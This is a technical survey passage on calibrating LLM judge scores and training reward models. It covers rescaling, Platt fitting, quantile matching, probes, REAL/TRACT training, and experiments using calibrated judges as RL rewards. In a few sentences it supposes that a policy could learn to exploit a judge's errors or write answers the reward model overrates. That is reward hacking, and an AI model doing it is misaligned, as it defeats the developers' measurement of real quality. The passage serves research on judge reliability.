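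The usual reply is that the model can already judge well and that this ability only needs to be elicited. There is good evidence for this. Zhao and colleagues describe a prompt with which GPT-3 called too many reviews positive, although its probabilities separated positive reviews from negative ones very well. Raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate. Llama's jump from 7 to 47 on sentence similarity also suggests that a strong preference for certain numbers was hiding a usable judgment.

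Correcting a judge's scores from its own outputs works only if the judge can already tell the answers apart. On HelpSteer2, the random-number correction raised Mistral's correlation with human ratings from 4.8 to 5.6. Asato and colleagues also tried reweighting the scores using the distribution of human ratings, which directly addresses the judges' overuse of the score 3, but the average correlation fell from 13.0 to 12.7. Number bias was evidently not the main reason these judges ranked the answers badly.

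The AK-47 example is consistent with both views. The trained model gave the right answer, so the untrained model may already have had the knowledge. Yet the untrained model rated its false answer 8 for correctness. GPT-5.4's score of 1 identified that 8 as a mistake, which no adjustment for favourite numbers would have done.

The reply therefore shows that judges often contain more information than their scores convey, which is consistent with the objection, but it gives no way to tell a successful correction from a harmful one without outside evidence. On HelpSteer2, the random-number correction followed the same steps as on summaries and looked just as reasonable. Only the human ratings showed that the answers most often deserved a 4 and that the correction was moving the judges' scores further towards 3.

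## Corrections and training that use reference scores

Reference scores supply the outside evidence that self-calibration lacks. They can come from people, an answer key or a more trusted judge. A developer can use them to correct a judge's scores without changing the judge, or to train the judge itself. The simplest corrections fit two parameters to a few dozen reference scores, which corrects the scale without changing the ranking of the answers. Improving the ranking requires more information about each answer, and usually many more reference scores.

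### Matching the average and the spread

If a judge is too generous and bunches its scores together, a straight line can fix both faults. Let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the average and standard deviation of the judge's scores, and $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ those of the human scores. The corrected score is

$$g(s) = \mu_h + \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_j}(s - \mu_j)$$

Suppose the judge's scores average 7.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while people's scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the judge's scores are rescaled linearly to match people's mean and standard deviation, a 7 becomes 4.5 and an 8 becomes 7.5.

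An ordinary least-squares line has the same form, but its slope is multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of scores. At a correlation of 0.4, the 7 becomes 5.4 and the 8 becomes 6.6. These are better guesses about individual answers, because an 8 from a weak judge is weak evidence of quality. But the corrected scores have a standard deviation of only 0.6, so they vary far less than people's scores do.

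*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who were surveyed afterwards about how well the conversation went. Four models scored each conversation's success from 0 to 10. The researchers fitted each correction to a small random set of conversations and tested it on the rest. They measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the corrected scores would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of human scores.

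| Correction | 8 labels | 32 labels | 128 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Least-squares line | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Matching average and spread | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Line chosen to minimise the distance | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Choosing the 32 conversations by search instead of at random lowered the last two figures for that size to 0.48 and 0.41. Züfle and colleagues recommend using a fixed set of 32 conversations and matching the average and spread, which needs no optimisation.

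None of this made the judges better at telling good conversations from bad ones, because adjusting scores along a line with a positive slope doesn't change their ranking. The judges' best rank correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.32.

### Platt fitting

When the score should be a probability, a straight line won't do, because it can go below 0 or above 1. Platt fitting uses an S-shaped curve instead:

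$$P(\text{correct} \mid s) = \sigma(As + B)$$

The developer chooses $A$ and $B$ to make a set of labels as probable as possible. If $p_i$ is the curve's value for answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, that means minimising

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

Suppose the fit gives $A = 1.2$ and $B = -8.4$. A score of 7 then means a 50% chance of being correct, because 1.2 × 7 − 8.4 = 0. A score of 8 gives $\sigma(1.2) = 0.77$, and a 9 gives 0.92. An answer with a score of 8 adds 0.26 to the loss if it is correct and 1.46 if it is wrong.

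The same curve works for ratings. For a scale from 1 to 5, the developer converts human ratings to values between 0 and 1, fits the curve and converts its output back to the original scale, so 0.77 becomes 1 + 4 × 0.77 ≈ 4.1.

### Quantile matching

Platt fitting assumes a particular shape of curve. Quantile matching lets the data determine the shape, by giving each judge score the human score that has the same rank in its own distribution. Let $F_J(s)$ be the share of the judge's scores that are at or below $s$, and $F_H$ the same for human scores. Then

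$$g(s) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(s)\big)$$

Here is how it works for a judge that gives mostly 7s and 8s:

| Score | Judge: share | Judge: at or below | People: share | People: at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| 6 | 5% | 5% | 25% | 55% |
| 7 | 45% | 50% | 20% | 75% |
| 8 | 40% | 90% | 15% | 90% |
| 9 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Half of the judge's scores are 7 or lower. The lowest score with at least half of the human ratings at or below it is 6, so the judge's 7 becomes a 6. The same method changes a 6 to a 4 and leaves an 8 and a 9 unchanged.

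The corrected scores still include no 5s or 7s, although people gave those scores to 40% of the answers. The judge gave 45% of the answers a 7, and a correction that depends only on the score has to change them all to the same value. This correction also moves each group of tied answers to the top of the range it covers, so the corrected average is 7.0, compared with a human average of 6.4. Using the middle of each range instead would turn a 7 into a 5 and an 8 into a 7, for an average of 6.15.

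The judge's token probabilities can separate answers that share the same most likely score. Answers A and B from the earlier comparison of readouts both had 7 as their most likely score, but the judge spread its probability over 6, 7 and 8 differently for each. Replacing those scores with 4, 6 and 8 and averaging them, weighted by the judge's probabilities, gives 6.2 for A and 6.8 for B.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested both versions against 15 other corrections. They used five datasets rated from 1 to 5 and about 62,600 scores from four judges, including GPT-5 and the open-weight Kimi K3. Their version is called streaming because it updates the two distributions after each new label. On a five-point scale, that only means keeping ten running counts. The table shows medians on answers held back from the fitting:

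| Correction | Absolute error | Change from raw scores | Distance from human distribution | Change from raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | −31% | 0.26 | −28% |
| Quantile matching with probabilities | 0.53 | −31% | 0.24 | −34% |
| Least-squares line | 0.55 | −28% | 0.36 | −1% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | −26% | 0.40 | +9% |

Isotonic regression finds the never-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error. Like the least-squares line, it reduced the error on individual answers but did not bring the distribution closer to people's.

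Correction did not improve agreement on ranking. Across all methods and datasets, the median Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. This limits the study's finding that correction lets a cheaper judge replace an expensive one. Averaged over the methods, correction closed 84% of the gap in error between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5. The cheaper judge's scores became about as close to human ratings as GPT-5's were, but it did not get better at picking the best answer.

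### Using the judge's written rationale

Suppose a judge gives two answers a 7. It explains one score with "clear, but omits a minor point" and the other with "fluent, but the main claim is wrong". A correction that reads only the number treats the two answers alike. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, add the explanation to the regression. They convert the written rationale $e$ to an embedding $\phi(e)$, a long list of numbers taken from the judge's final layer, and predict the human score from that and the judge's own score $b$:

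$$f(e,b) = w^\top \phi(e) + a\,b + c$$

With $w = 0$, $a = 1$ and $c = 0$, the formula returns the judge's original score, so in principle the fit can only improve on it. But an embedding has so many entries that the fit could match a small set of labels by chance. The researchers therefore penalise large weights and choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation, which tests each setting on labels left out of the fit.

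They tested two small judges on summaries rated from 1 to 7 and on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, which use a five-point scale. They fitted the regression to 859 summary labels and about 2,030 helpfulness labels.

| Judge and task | Squared error, before | After | Spearman correlation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-7B, summaries | 6.35 | 2.63 | 0.315 | 0.292 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | 4.70 | 2.70 | 0.212 | 0.176 |
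| Prometheus-7B, helpfulness | 2.23 | 1.43 | 0.152 | 0.244 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 2.19 | 1.37 | 0.186 | 0.243 |

The error fell in every case, but ranking improved on only one of the two tasks. Most of the drop in error probably comes from matching the average human rating. For any set of predictions, the squared error is at least $\text{Var}(h)(1-r^2)$, where $\text{Var}(h)$ is the variance of the human ratings and $r$ is the Pearson correlation between predictions and ratings. Llama's corrected scores for summaries had an error of 2.70 and a correlation of 0.225, so the variance can't be much above 2.84. Giving every summary the average human rating would therefore give an error of about 2.84 at most, which is far below the raw judge's 4.70 and close to the corrected 2.70.

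An uncorrected judge of 70 billion parameters ranked summaries better than the corrected small judge, with a Spearman correlation of 0.476, but its scores were less accurate, with a squared error of 5.14. A developer would do better with the large judge for choosing the best of several answers and with the corrected small judge for accurate scores.

Rationales helped ranking much more when the researchers fitted the regression to comparisons. The judge assessed two answers separately, and the regression used both scores and the difference between the two embeddings. On OffsetBias, where each pair contains a good answer and a fluent one with a serious error, 680 labels raised Llama's accuracy from 61.5% to 80.0%. On Nectar, a set of answers ranked by GPT-4, Llama's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 63.5% even with 8,390 labels, while Prometheus's rose from 62.5% to 71.1%.

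The main claim of the published version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026), is that the corrected judges consistently beat the originals on the measures that the regression optimises, which matches these results.

This kind of regression could also include the answer's length. The label-free length correction cannot separate differences in quality from bias, but human scores for long and short answers would show how much of the length effect is also present in them.

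### Linear probes

A judge's internal state may contain information that its rationale leaves out. A linear probe reads it directly. As the judge processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at one position by fitted weights and adds them up:

$$\hat p = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b$$

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, fitted probes to judges that reason about two answers and then choose one. The probe reads the last token of the judge's output and is trained to predict 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Minimising the Brier score pushes the probe's output, $\hat p$, towards the true probability that the judge is right. This probability describes the verdict rather than the quality of either answer. But if the judge picks A and the probe gives 0.7, a developer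 can use 0.7 as a soft label for A over B.

The labelled pairs came from a benchmark called PPE, which contains 12,700 pairs with a correct and an incorrect answer and 10,200 pairs with human preferences. The researchers compared the probe with the judge's stated confidence and with the share of ten repeated verdicts that agreed with the majority. The table gives the expected calibration error:

| Judge and test set | Stated confidence | Ten verdicts | Probe |
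|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, PPE correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe was much better calibrated on held-out PPE pairs and used about a tenth of the compute needed for ten verdicts. It was also better calibrated on JudgeBench, which it was not trained on, but not on RewardBench. The judges are right more often on RewardBench, so the probabilities that suited PPE were too low there, while stated confidence, which is usually too high, happened to be about right. A probe also requires access to the judge's activations.

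### How many labels a correction needs

The simplest corrections need few labels. Züfle and colleagues settled on 32. Subasic and colleagues tested quantile matching and other methods that update as labels arrive, and found that stopping after 200 labels gave a median error about as low as using the whole pool. Stopping after 100 raised the error by only about 2%. For methods fitted all at once, ten times as many labels reduced the error by just 4.3%. Sahoo and colleagues' method fits thousands of weights, but it had lower squared error than the original judges with as few as 86 labels for summaries and 203 for helpfulness.

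A rough calculation shows why. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of 32 ratings is typically off by $1.2/\sqrt{32} = 0.21$ points, and the average of 200 by 0.08. Beyond 200 ratings, the remaining error comes mostly from the judge's mistakes about individual answers, which can't be fixed by fitting the same two-number correction to more labels.

Setting a threshold requires more care. To check that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, a developer needs 64 labelled answers near that score, since $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/64} = 0.05$. These answers should be separate from the ones used for fitting.

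The numbers above are for one task and one judge. On BiGGen Bench, where each prompt comes with its own rubric, none of the 17 methods that Subasic and colleagues tested worked well, however many labels they had. A single curve can't fit a judge that is harsh under one rubric and lenient under another, so Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each rubric or quality.

### Training a judge on numeric scores

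With tens of thousands of labels, a developer can train the judge itself. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the loss $-\log p(s^*)$, where $p(s^*)$ is the probability the judge assigns to the reference score $s^*$. This loss treats the digits as unrelated words. Suppose the reference score is 5. One judge puts 0.4 of its probability on 5 and 0.6 on 4, and another puts 0.4 on 5 and 0.6 on 1. Both have a loss of $-\log 0.4 = 0.92$, although the first judge's errors are one point and the second's are four.

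Regression-aware training uses the expected score instead. For the judge that wavers between 5 and 4 it is 4.4, with a squared error of 0.36. For the one that wavers between 5 and 1 it is 2.6, with a squared error of 5.76. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, describe how this idea developed. An earlier method, RAFT, adds the squared error to the ordinary loss. If $x$ is the prompt, $c$ the judge's written reasoning and $\hat y$ the expected score after that reasoning, the part of the loss that concerns the score is

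$$(\hat y - s^*)^2 - \lambda \log p(s^* \mid x, c)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the ordinary loss. RAFT trains the judge on reasoning supplied with the data, but in use the judge scores answers after writing its own reasoning. TRACT addresses this mismatch in two stages. It first trains a temporary judge with RAFT and has that judge write new reasoning for every example. It then trains the final judge on the new reasoning with the original reference scores.

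TRACT treats all of this reasoning as equally good. REAL uses reinforcement learning to identify which reasoning leads to accurate scores. The judge reasons through each example several times (16 in the main experiments with Mistral), and the reward for each attempt is the negative of the loss above. The update makes reasoning with above-average reward more likely. It also adjusts the score probabilities directly, because the correct score is known.

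A reward of 1 for the exact score and 0 for any other would give less guidance. Suppose two lines of reasoning both lead the judge to write the correct score, 5, but their expected scores are 4.99 and 4.70. Both would earn a reward of 1. REAL's squared error is 0.0001 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so it favours the first, which leaves less doubt.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on about 100,000 scored answers and tested them on four benchmarks. These are average Spearman correlations with the reference scores:

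| Judge | Before training | RAFT | TRACT | RL with a right-or-wrong reward | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.508 | 0.558 | 0.622 | 0.627 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.488 | 0.611 | 0.638 | 0.640 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.588 | 0.628 | not tested | not tested | 0.700 |

(Mistral's starting figure is from after a short warm-up, because the original model did not follow the scoring format.)

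REAL improved both ranking and scale. For Mistral, the typical error fell from 1.10 points with TRACT to 0.97 with REAL. The advantage over TRACT came entirely from unfamiliar benchmarks. On the test set that matches the training data, REAL did slightly worse, with 0.934 against TRACT's 0.937 for Mistral and 0.921 against 0.947 for Qwen3-8B. Some of the reference scores came from GPT-4 rather than people, so part of the gain is closer agreement with another model judge.

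### Learning scores from comparisons

A judge can learn to give numeric scores from preference labels, which are more plentiful than reference scores. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge this way on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. The worse answer in each pair was a model's response to a distorted version of the prompt for chat, and an incorrect answer for mathematics. During training, the judge scored each answer from 0 to 10 in a separate call, and both calls received a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score.

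The team also trained judges that saw both answers together and gave a verdict, two scores, or both. These variants performed about equally well. The main comparison was between the pointwise judge and the pairwise judge that gave only a verdict. On PPE's correctness pairs, a pairwise judge had to be right in both orders:

| Model | Pairwise: right in both orders | Pairwise: verdict flipped | Pointwise: right | Pointwise: tied |
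|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 8B | 39.1% | 36.8% | 53.8% | 9.4% |
| J1 70B | 61.2% | 21.9% | 65.0% | 13.7% |

An extra reward for consistency across the two orders raised the 8B pairwise judge to 43.9%. The test favours pointwise judges, though, because random guessing passes it 25% of the time with pairwise choices and up to 50% with scores. The pointwise judges were 58.5% and 71.9% accurate if ties count as half right, while the pairwise judges averaged 58.8% and 72.6% when each order was graded separately. So training on comparisons alone was enough to teach a pointwise judge to rank about as well as a pairwise one.

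The reward does not set the scale of the judge's scores. It is the same whether the judge scores a pair 9 and 2 or 6 and 5, and it does not require a 6 to mean the same thing on every prompt.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tackles that problem with an ordinal probabilistic reward model. For each answer, the model produces a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that the chosen answer $y_c$ beats the rejected one $y_r$ is the chance that a rating drawn for $y_c$ exceeds one drawn for $y_r$:

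$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_s p_c(s) \sum_{t<s} p_r(t)$$

In the quantile-matching example, the scores 6, 7 and 8 have probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45 for the chosen answer and 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 for the rejected one. The chosen answer wins with a 7 against a 6 (0.50 × 0.20) or with an 8 against a 6 or 7 (0.45 × 0.70), so its probability of winning is 0.415. The training loss is $-\log 0.415 = 0.88$. Ties don't count as wins, so training pushes the chosen answer's score towards the top of the scale and the rejected one's towards the bottom, even if both answers are good.

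To anchor the scale, the researchers label some answers "good", "normal" or "bad" and divide the ratings into three matching ranges. If both answers in a pair are good, the model must rate both in the top range and the chosen one higher. The other pairs need only ordinary preference labels.

The version based on Qwen2.5-32B averaged 74.2% on four reward-model benchmarks without the quality labels and 73.9% with them, so the labels did little for ranking. GPT-4o, the best of the earlier models in the comparison, reached 71.3%. Because these benchmarks are built on choosing between answers, they can't show whether the labels gave the ratings a stable meaning.

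The Indian company Gnani.AI rewarded ranking and calibration together when it trained the judge described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. The judge reads two answers, reasons about them, and gives each a helpfulness score along with a ranking that records which is better and by how much. Its reward has these parts:

| Part of the verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ranking favours the right answer | +4 |
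| Error $d_r$ in the ranking | $-1.2\,H_{1.5}(d_r)$ |
| Errors $d_1$ and $d_2$ in the two scores | $-0.6\,[H_1(d_1) + H_1(d_2)]$ |
| Scores and ranking contradict each other | −0.5 |
| Unreadable verdict | −8 in total |

$H_\delta$ is the Huber loss, which is half the squared error up to $\delta$ and grows linearly beyond it, so one outlying score can't dominate. If the judge favours the right answer but is off by 1 in the ranking and by 1 and 2 in the scores, its reward is 4 − 0.6 − 1.2 = 2.2. The developers also adjusted the reward across each batch so that the judge gave each ranking value about as often as it appeared in the labels. This reduced the mismatch between the two distributions from 0.327 to 0.083 without lowering accuracy.

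The judge has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 262,834 examples, with every pair shown in both orders. It scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, which measures ranking, compared with 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters. On the hardest questions, where style and substance favour different answers, the scores were 86.4% and 77.4%. Gemini Flash labelled the Indian-language pairs, so the judge learned Gemini's scale. Gnani.AI has not compared the judge with the preferences of people who speak those languages.

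### When topics, answer writers or judges change

A correction describes one judge's scores on one collection of answers. Bayes' rule shows what happens when the collection changes. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are right, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{right})}{P(s \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose the Platt curve that turned an 8 into 0.77 came from a set where half the answers were right. On a harder topic where only 20% are right, an 8 should mean 0.45, even if the judge responds to right and wrong answers as before. If training improves the policy until 80% of its answers are right, an 8 should mean 0.93. The order of the answers doesn't change, but a fixed threshold now lets through the wrong set of answers. The probes of Radharapu and colleagues probably had the same weakness on RewardBench.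 When only the share of right answers has changed, a few new labels are enough to re-estimate $B$.

The problem is worse if the scores the judge gives to wrong answers also change. If the policy learns to write confident errors, scores of 8 can become common among wrong answers, and the whole calibration curve is then out of date. Only new labels for the policy's current answers would reveal this.

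To test a large change of topic and speaker, Züfle and colleagues took corrections fitted to chats between strangers and applied them to 200 calls about flight bookings, most of them with AI agents. Matching the judges' averages and spreads cut the average distance between different judges' distributions of overall scores from 1.44 to 0.29. The judges therefore still shared a scale, but it may not have been the right one. People had only compared these calls, so there were no human scores to check it against. Even with a shared scale, most judges were no better at picking the more capable agent than a rule that always chose the shorter call, which was right 65% of the time. Human raters agreed with one another 84% of the time.

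A new judge version also needs a new fit. A curve can correct for a general drift towards leniency, but Zhang and Yang's comparison of judge versions showed that such a curve may explain little of the change in individual scores. A probe depends even more on its judge, because the old weights don't work on a new model's activations, which have a different layout.

When a developer replaces the judge, the human scores for a fixed set of answers stay valid, so the developer only has to run the new judge on that set and refit the correction. New answers need new human scores, however, and during reinforcement learning the policy's answers change with every update.

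## What calibrated scores do for reward models and trained policies

Better-calibrated scores could make a reward model more accurate, meaning that it agrees more often with people about which of two answers is better. They could also help a developer pick the best of several answers, or produce a better policy, which is usually the goal. Improving one of these does not guarantee improving the others. Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but a policy writes new answers throughout training and can learn to write ones that the reward model overrates.

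### The missing comparison

To test self-calibration most directly, a developer would train two reward models on one judge's scores for the same set of answers, one using the raw scores and the other using the self-calibrated scores, with all other settings equal. The developer would then train a policy against each reward model and have people compare the two policies. Few, if any, such experiments have been published. Asato and colleagues, for example, assessed their random-number correction by its agreement with human ratings, so its effect on training is unknown.

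Some experiments come close to testing whether calibrating a judge's scores improves the policies trained on them. Policies improved when Huang and colleagues trained them on length-corrected rewards, but that correction addresses length rather than how a judge uses numbers. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used a calibrated judge to label 89 pairs of answers, then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on them. In a blind comparison with the starting model on held-out prompts, the trained model won 18 times, lost twice and tied four times, but an uncalibrated judge might have produced the same improvement.

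Self-calibration may also have only a small effect on a reward model. If a correction reverses the order of 5% of the training pairs and 60% of those reversals are right, it fixes 3% of the labels and makes 2% wrong, so label accuracy rises by one percentage point.

### Label accuracy, reward-model accuracy and policy quality

A gain of one or two percentage points in label accuracy can improve the trained policy. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies that differed only in the prompt that produced the AI labels. Labels from a basic prompt agreed with people 76.1% of the time, and labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning agreed 78.0% of the time. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length.

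The accuracy of the two reward models pointed the other way. On held-out human preferences, the reward model behind the worse policy was right 77.9% of the time, and the one behind the better policy only 74.2%. The table adds the results of the team's main experiment, in which people compared each policy's summaries with the starting model's:

| Source of the labels | Reward model's accuracy | Policy's win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
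|---|---|---|---|
| **Main experiment** | | | |
| People | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed prompt | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| **Comparison of prompts** | | | |
| PaLM 2 L, basic prompt | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 L, detailed prompt | 74.2% | 67% | 63% |

In the main experiment, replacing the large judge with the smallest one lowered the reward model's accuracy by almost 8 points, but the length-adjusted win rate stayed at 59%.

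The mismatch could have several causes. Accuracy measures how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly but not the size of its errors. A model that gets nine pairs right by 0.1 points each and the tenth pair wrong by 3 points is 90% accurate, but the tenth pair has far more influence on training. The training algorithm in this study subtracts a baseline without dividing by the spread of the rewards, so the size of each error affects the policy update. The test pairs also include summaries from other models, and a reward model could rank those well and the policy's own badly.

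Chance may also have played a part, since each prompt had only one policy. Lee and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from two policies. They think the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result.

### Direct RLAIF

Lee and colleagues tested direct RLAIF, which uses the judge's expected score as the reward, with PaLM 2 XS as the judge. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. In helpful dialogue, the win rate was 66%, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

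The closest comparison is with the policy whose reward model learned from PaLM 2 XS's pairwise choices, which the researchers call same-size RLAIF. People preferred the direct RLAIF summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after the length adjustment. This was early evidence that a judge's numeric scores can train a good policy, but it doesn't show that scores are better than choices, because the two methods differ in several ways:

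| | Same-size RLAIF | Direct RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Choice between two summaries | Score for one summary |
| Reasoning before the judgment | Yes | No |
| Source of the reward | A reward model that imitates the judge | The judge itself |
| Answers the judge sees | Existing summaries | The policy's current summaries |

The researchers credit the improvement to asking the judge directly and to avoiding a reward model that becomes outdated. PaLM 2 XS's strong position bias may also have given scores an advantage, because it left many pairwise labels with little information. A developer could isolate the effect of the score format by training one reward model on the judge's scores and another on its choices, using the same summaries.

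Direct RLAIF also doesn't test the effect of calibration, because it used uncorrected expected scores as rewards. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) likewise trains a policy on numeric scores that a language model gives during training.

### A calibrated probability as the reward

In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor published a more detailed test of a calibrated reward. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter "decision model" from their company, FuturixAI. It is a language model with an added output layer that gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question without generating text.

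For each solution to a mathematics problem, the judge answers the question "Is the assistant's final answer to this math problem correct?" It does this twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and the researchers average the two probabilities of "correct". They then apply a version of Platt fitting to the average, $p$:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

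The values of $a$ and $b$ were fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions from four other models and kept fixed during training. The result, $r$, is the reward. The judge is not given the correct answer.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 5,584 problems for 100 steps using GRPO without division by the standard deviation. At each step it wrote eight solutions to each of 32 problems.

The researchers compared five conditions: the decision model, an answer key, a random reward of 0 or 1, no training, and a "softmax judge", which is the ordinary language model on which the decision model is based. They gave the softmax judge the same prompt as the decision model and computed its reward from the token probabilities of the two options. They also averaged over orders in the same way and did a separate Platt fit for it on the same labels.

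The fitted values show how differently the two judges used probabilities. For the decision model, $a$ was 1.036 and $b$ was −0.556, which turns a probability of 0.80 into 0.71. For the softmax judge, $a$ was 0.718 and $b$ was −0.799, which turns 0.80 into 0.55.

All the test results come from answer keys:

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average tokens on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
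| No training | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% | 863 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 856 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 1,049 |

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the decision model's policy did about as well as the one trained with the answer key, with a difference of 0.1 points and a 95% interval from 1.75 points worse to 1.5 points better. The random reward is an important control because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. Here it added 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant. The two AIME competitions have 30 problems each, too few to detect differences between the judges.

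Rewards from the decision model and the answer key both led the policy to write longer solutions. The extra reasoning was probably useful rather than a sign of reward hacking, because the answer key doesn't reward length itself.

### What the experiment compares

The experiment had no condition with uncalibrated scores. Both judges had the same correction for position bias and the same kind of calibration, so the experiment compares only their readouts. When the researchers trained a new output layer on the ordinary model's activations, it still predicted correctness less accurately than the decision model on three of four benchmarks. The decision model's earlier training had evidently changed what its activations contain, so the readouts differ in more than their last layer.

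The two trained policies also did not differ significantly. The decision model's policy led by 1.3 points on MATH500, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, but halfway through training it had been behind, at 73.9% against 74.8%. Each reward had one training run, and testing the same checkpoint twice could change its score by about a point. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains the better policy. They point out that a 27-billion-parameter judge may help a 1.7-billion-parameter policy simply because the judge is much stronger.

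A run with the decision model's raw probabilities might have gone almost as well, because calibration shifts their log-odds by a nearly constant amount. Raw probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50 become 0.85 and 0.36, so their order stays the same and the gap between them grows from 0.40 to 0.48. Calibration changed the softmax judge's scores more, so comparing runs with and without calibration would be more informative with that judge.

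### Calibration while the policy changes

The experiment's most distinctive evidence is about how well the judges' calibration held up on the policy's own solutions. The researchers checked all 25,600 solutions from each run against the answer key, without using the results as a reward:

| Measure | Decision model | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
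| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Ranked the only right answer in a group first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

The decision model had about half the calibration error, and the gap between its average reward and the policy's true accuracy stayed stable throughout. If the policy had been learning to exploit the judge's errors, the average reward would have risen above the policy's true accuracy.

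Both judges were too cautious, but GRPO cancels the part of that error shared by every answer in a group. Differences in ranking still affect the policy. When only one solution in a group of eight was right, the decision model ranked it first 7 percentage points more often than the other judge did, so it was also clearly better at picking the best of several candidates.

That advantage could improve the policy only to a limited extent, because in 57% of groups the eight solutions were all right or all wrong, leaving no difference in correctness to detect. As a result, the policies trained with the two judges did not reliably differ, even though the judges' probabilities and picks clearly did.

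### Harder problems and other subjects

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained policies on the 1,758 problems that the starting model solved in at most three of eight attempts. When every solution in a group is wrong, an answer key gives each one a 0 and the policy learns nothing. The researchers therefore had the decision model also estimate where each solution first goes wrong, and gave partial credit for the steps before that point:

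$$r_{\text{step}} = r + 0.5\,(1 - r)\,g$$

Here $g$ is the expected share of the solution that comes before the first error. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the judge gives a 20% chance that it contains no error, a 60% chance that the first error is in step 6 and a 20% chance that it is in step 9. Then $g$ = 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.66. If the probability of a correct final answer is 0.1, the reward is about 0.40.

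After 50 steps of training, these were the results:

| Reward | MATH500 | Hardest level of MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 44.8% |
| Decision model alone | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Answer key | 75.3% | 50.6% |
| Answer key, with partial credit for wrong answers | 75.7% | 52.1% |

The decision model alone helped, but less than the answer key did. The differences between the three trained policies were not significant, though the researchers think the decision model's shortfall is real because accuracy on the training problems followed the same pattern.

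The judge was overconfident on these problems, giving solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being right when only 17% were. Right solutions earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than under the answer key, which would give them 1 and 0. Part of the reduction in the gap was deliberate, since partial credit alone would give a typical wrong solution about 0.25.

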